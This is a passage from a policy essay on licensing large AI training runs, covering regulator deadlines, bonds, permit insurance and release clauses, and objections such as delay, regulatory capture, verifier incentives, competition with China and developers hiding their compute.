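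The regulator would need a deadline so that the supplier knew by a fixed date whether it had a customer. American law set such a deadline in 1938, when it gave the FDA 60 days to reject a new drug. Congress lengthened this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. The contract would also have to require the developer to apply in good faith, because a developer that no longer wanted the cluster could otherwise try to have its application refused.

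**Bonds.** American coal companies must post a bond before they get a permit to mine, so that money is available to restore the land. An AI developer could similarly post a bond and lose it if it committed to a large run without permission. In the earlier example, the developer gained $1.7 billion by spending $4 billion before a review, so a bond of more than $1.7 billion would make waiting the better choice.

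Developers would find a threat to take the bond easier to believe than a threat to halt the run, because taking the bond destroys nothing useful. But the regulator would have to collect the money before the developer started spending, and few small companies could afford it. A fine would work equally well against a company certain to be able to pay.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance for harm their models cause. Insurance against a refused permit would instead resemble the political-risk policies that some companies buy in case a foreign government cancels a licence. If a refusal had a 5 percent chance and would cost the example developer $270 million, the premium would be at least $13.5 million. But if the government banned all large runs, every developer would claim at once, possibly for more than insurers could pay.

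A release clause tied to an early decision looks the most practical of these. It uses contract terms that lawyers already know, and it lets the developer reserve scarce capacity without risking hundreds of millions of dollars on the regulator's decision.

### Objections

A slow licensing system could delay developers by months in a market where leads are short. Salvador considers this a serious problem, but notes that the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months would be too long to wait before signing a contract for a cluster, because another company could take it. A 30-day provisional decision would do much less harm, and the fuller review could take place during the thirteen months between signing and pretraining. If the contract had a release clause, the developer could still afford a refusal during that time.

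A regulator can become too close to the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement about crew alerts, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. In a related criticism of Amodei's plan, reported by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous work with the government's endorsement.

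The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers partly because the government lacks expertise. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, defends this approach, arguing that specialists would compete with each other and could update their methods as the technology changed. Salvador doubts that a handful of developers could support a competitive market and worries about giving small firms access to such valuable models.

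The bill also gives verifiers mixed incentives. A verifier could lose its licence if the models it approved turned out to be unsafe, and it would have to be financially independent of the industry. But the developer would hire the verifier, and people harmed by a model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Having the government assign verifiers, instead of letting developers choose them, would remove one source of pressure on them.

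According to InfoCom, President Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei would respond by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stopping Chinese companies from using data centers remotely, which would give American companies more time to be careful. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek an international ban. Both approaches depend on things a licensing agency can't control. The objection that China could catch up is strongest against an open-ended pause and fairly weak against a review that finishes before the cluster is ready.

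A developer could evade a permission requirement by training in secret or understating its compute. Salvador thinks this is one of the easier problems, because few data centers can handle such large runs and the enormous spending is hard to hide. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, as banks do, which would make it harder to split a training run between suppliers. Inspectors could also audit large data centers at random.

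That reply is partly out of date because Salvador relied on a rule in the now revoked Executive Order 14110 that made owners report their large computing clusters. A licensing law would need to restore that rule. Even then, as training becomes more efficient, more of the dangerous runs will fit into clusters too small for anyone to notice.
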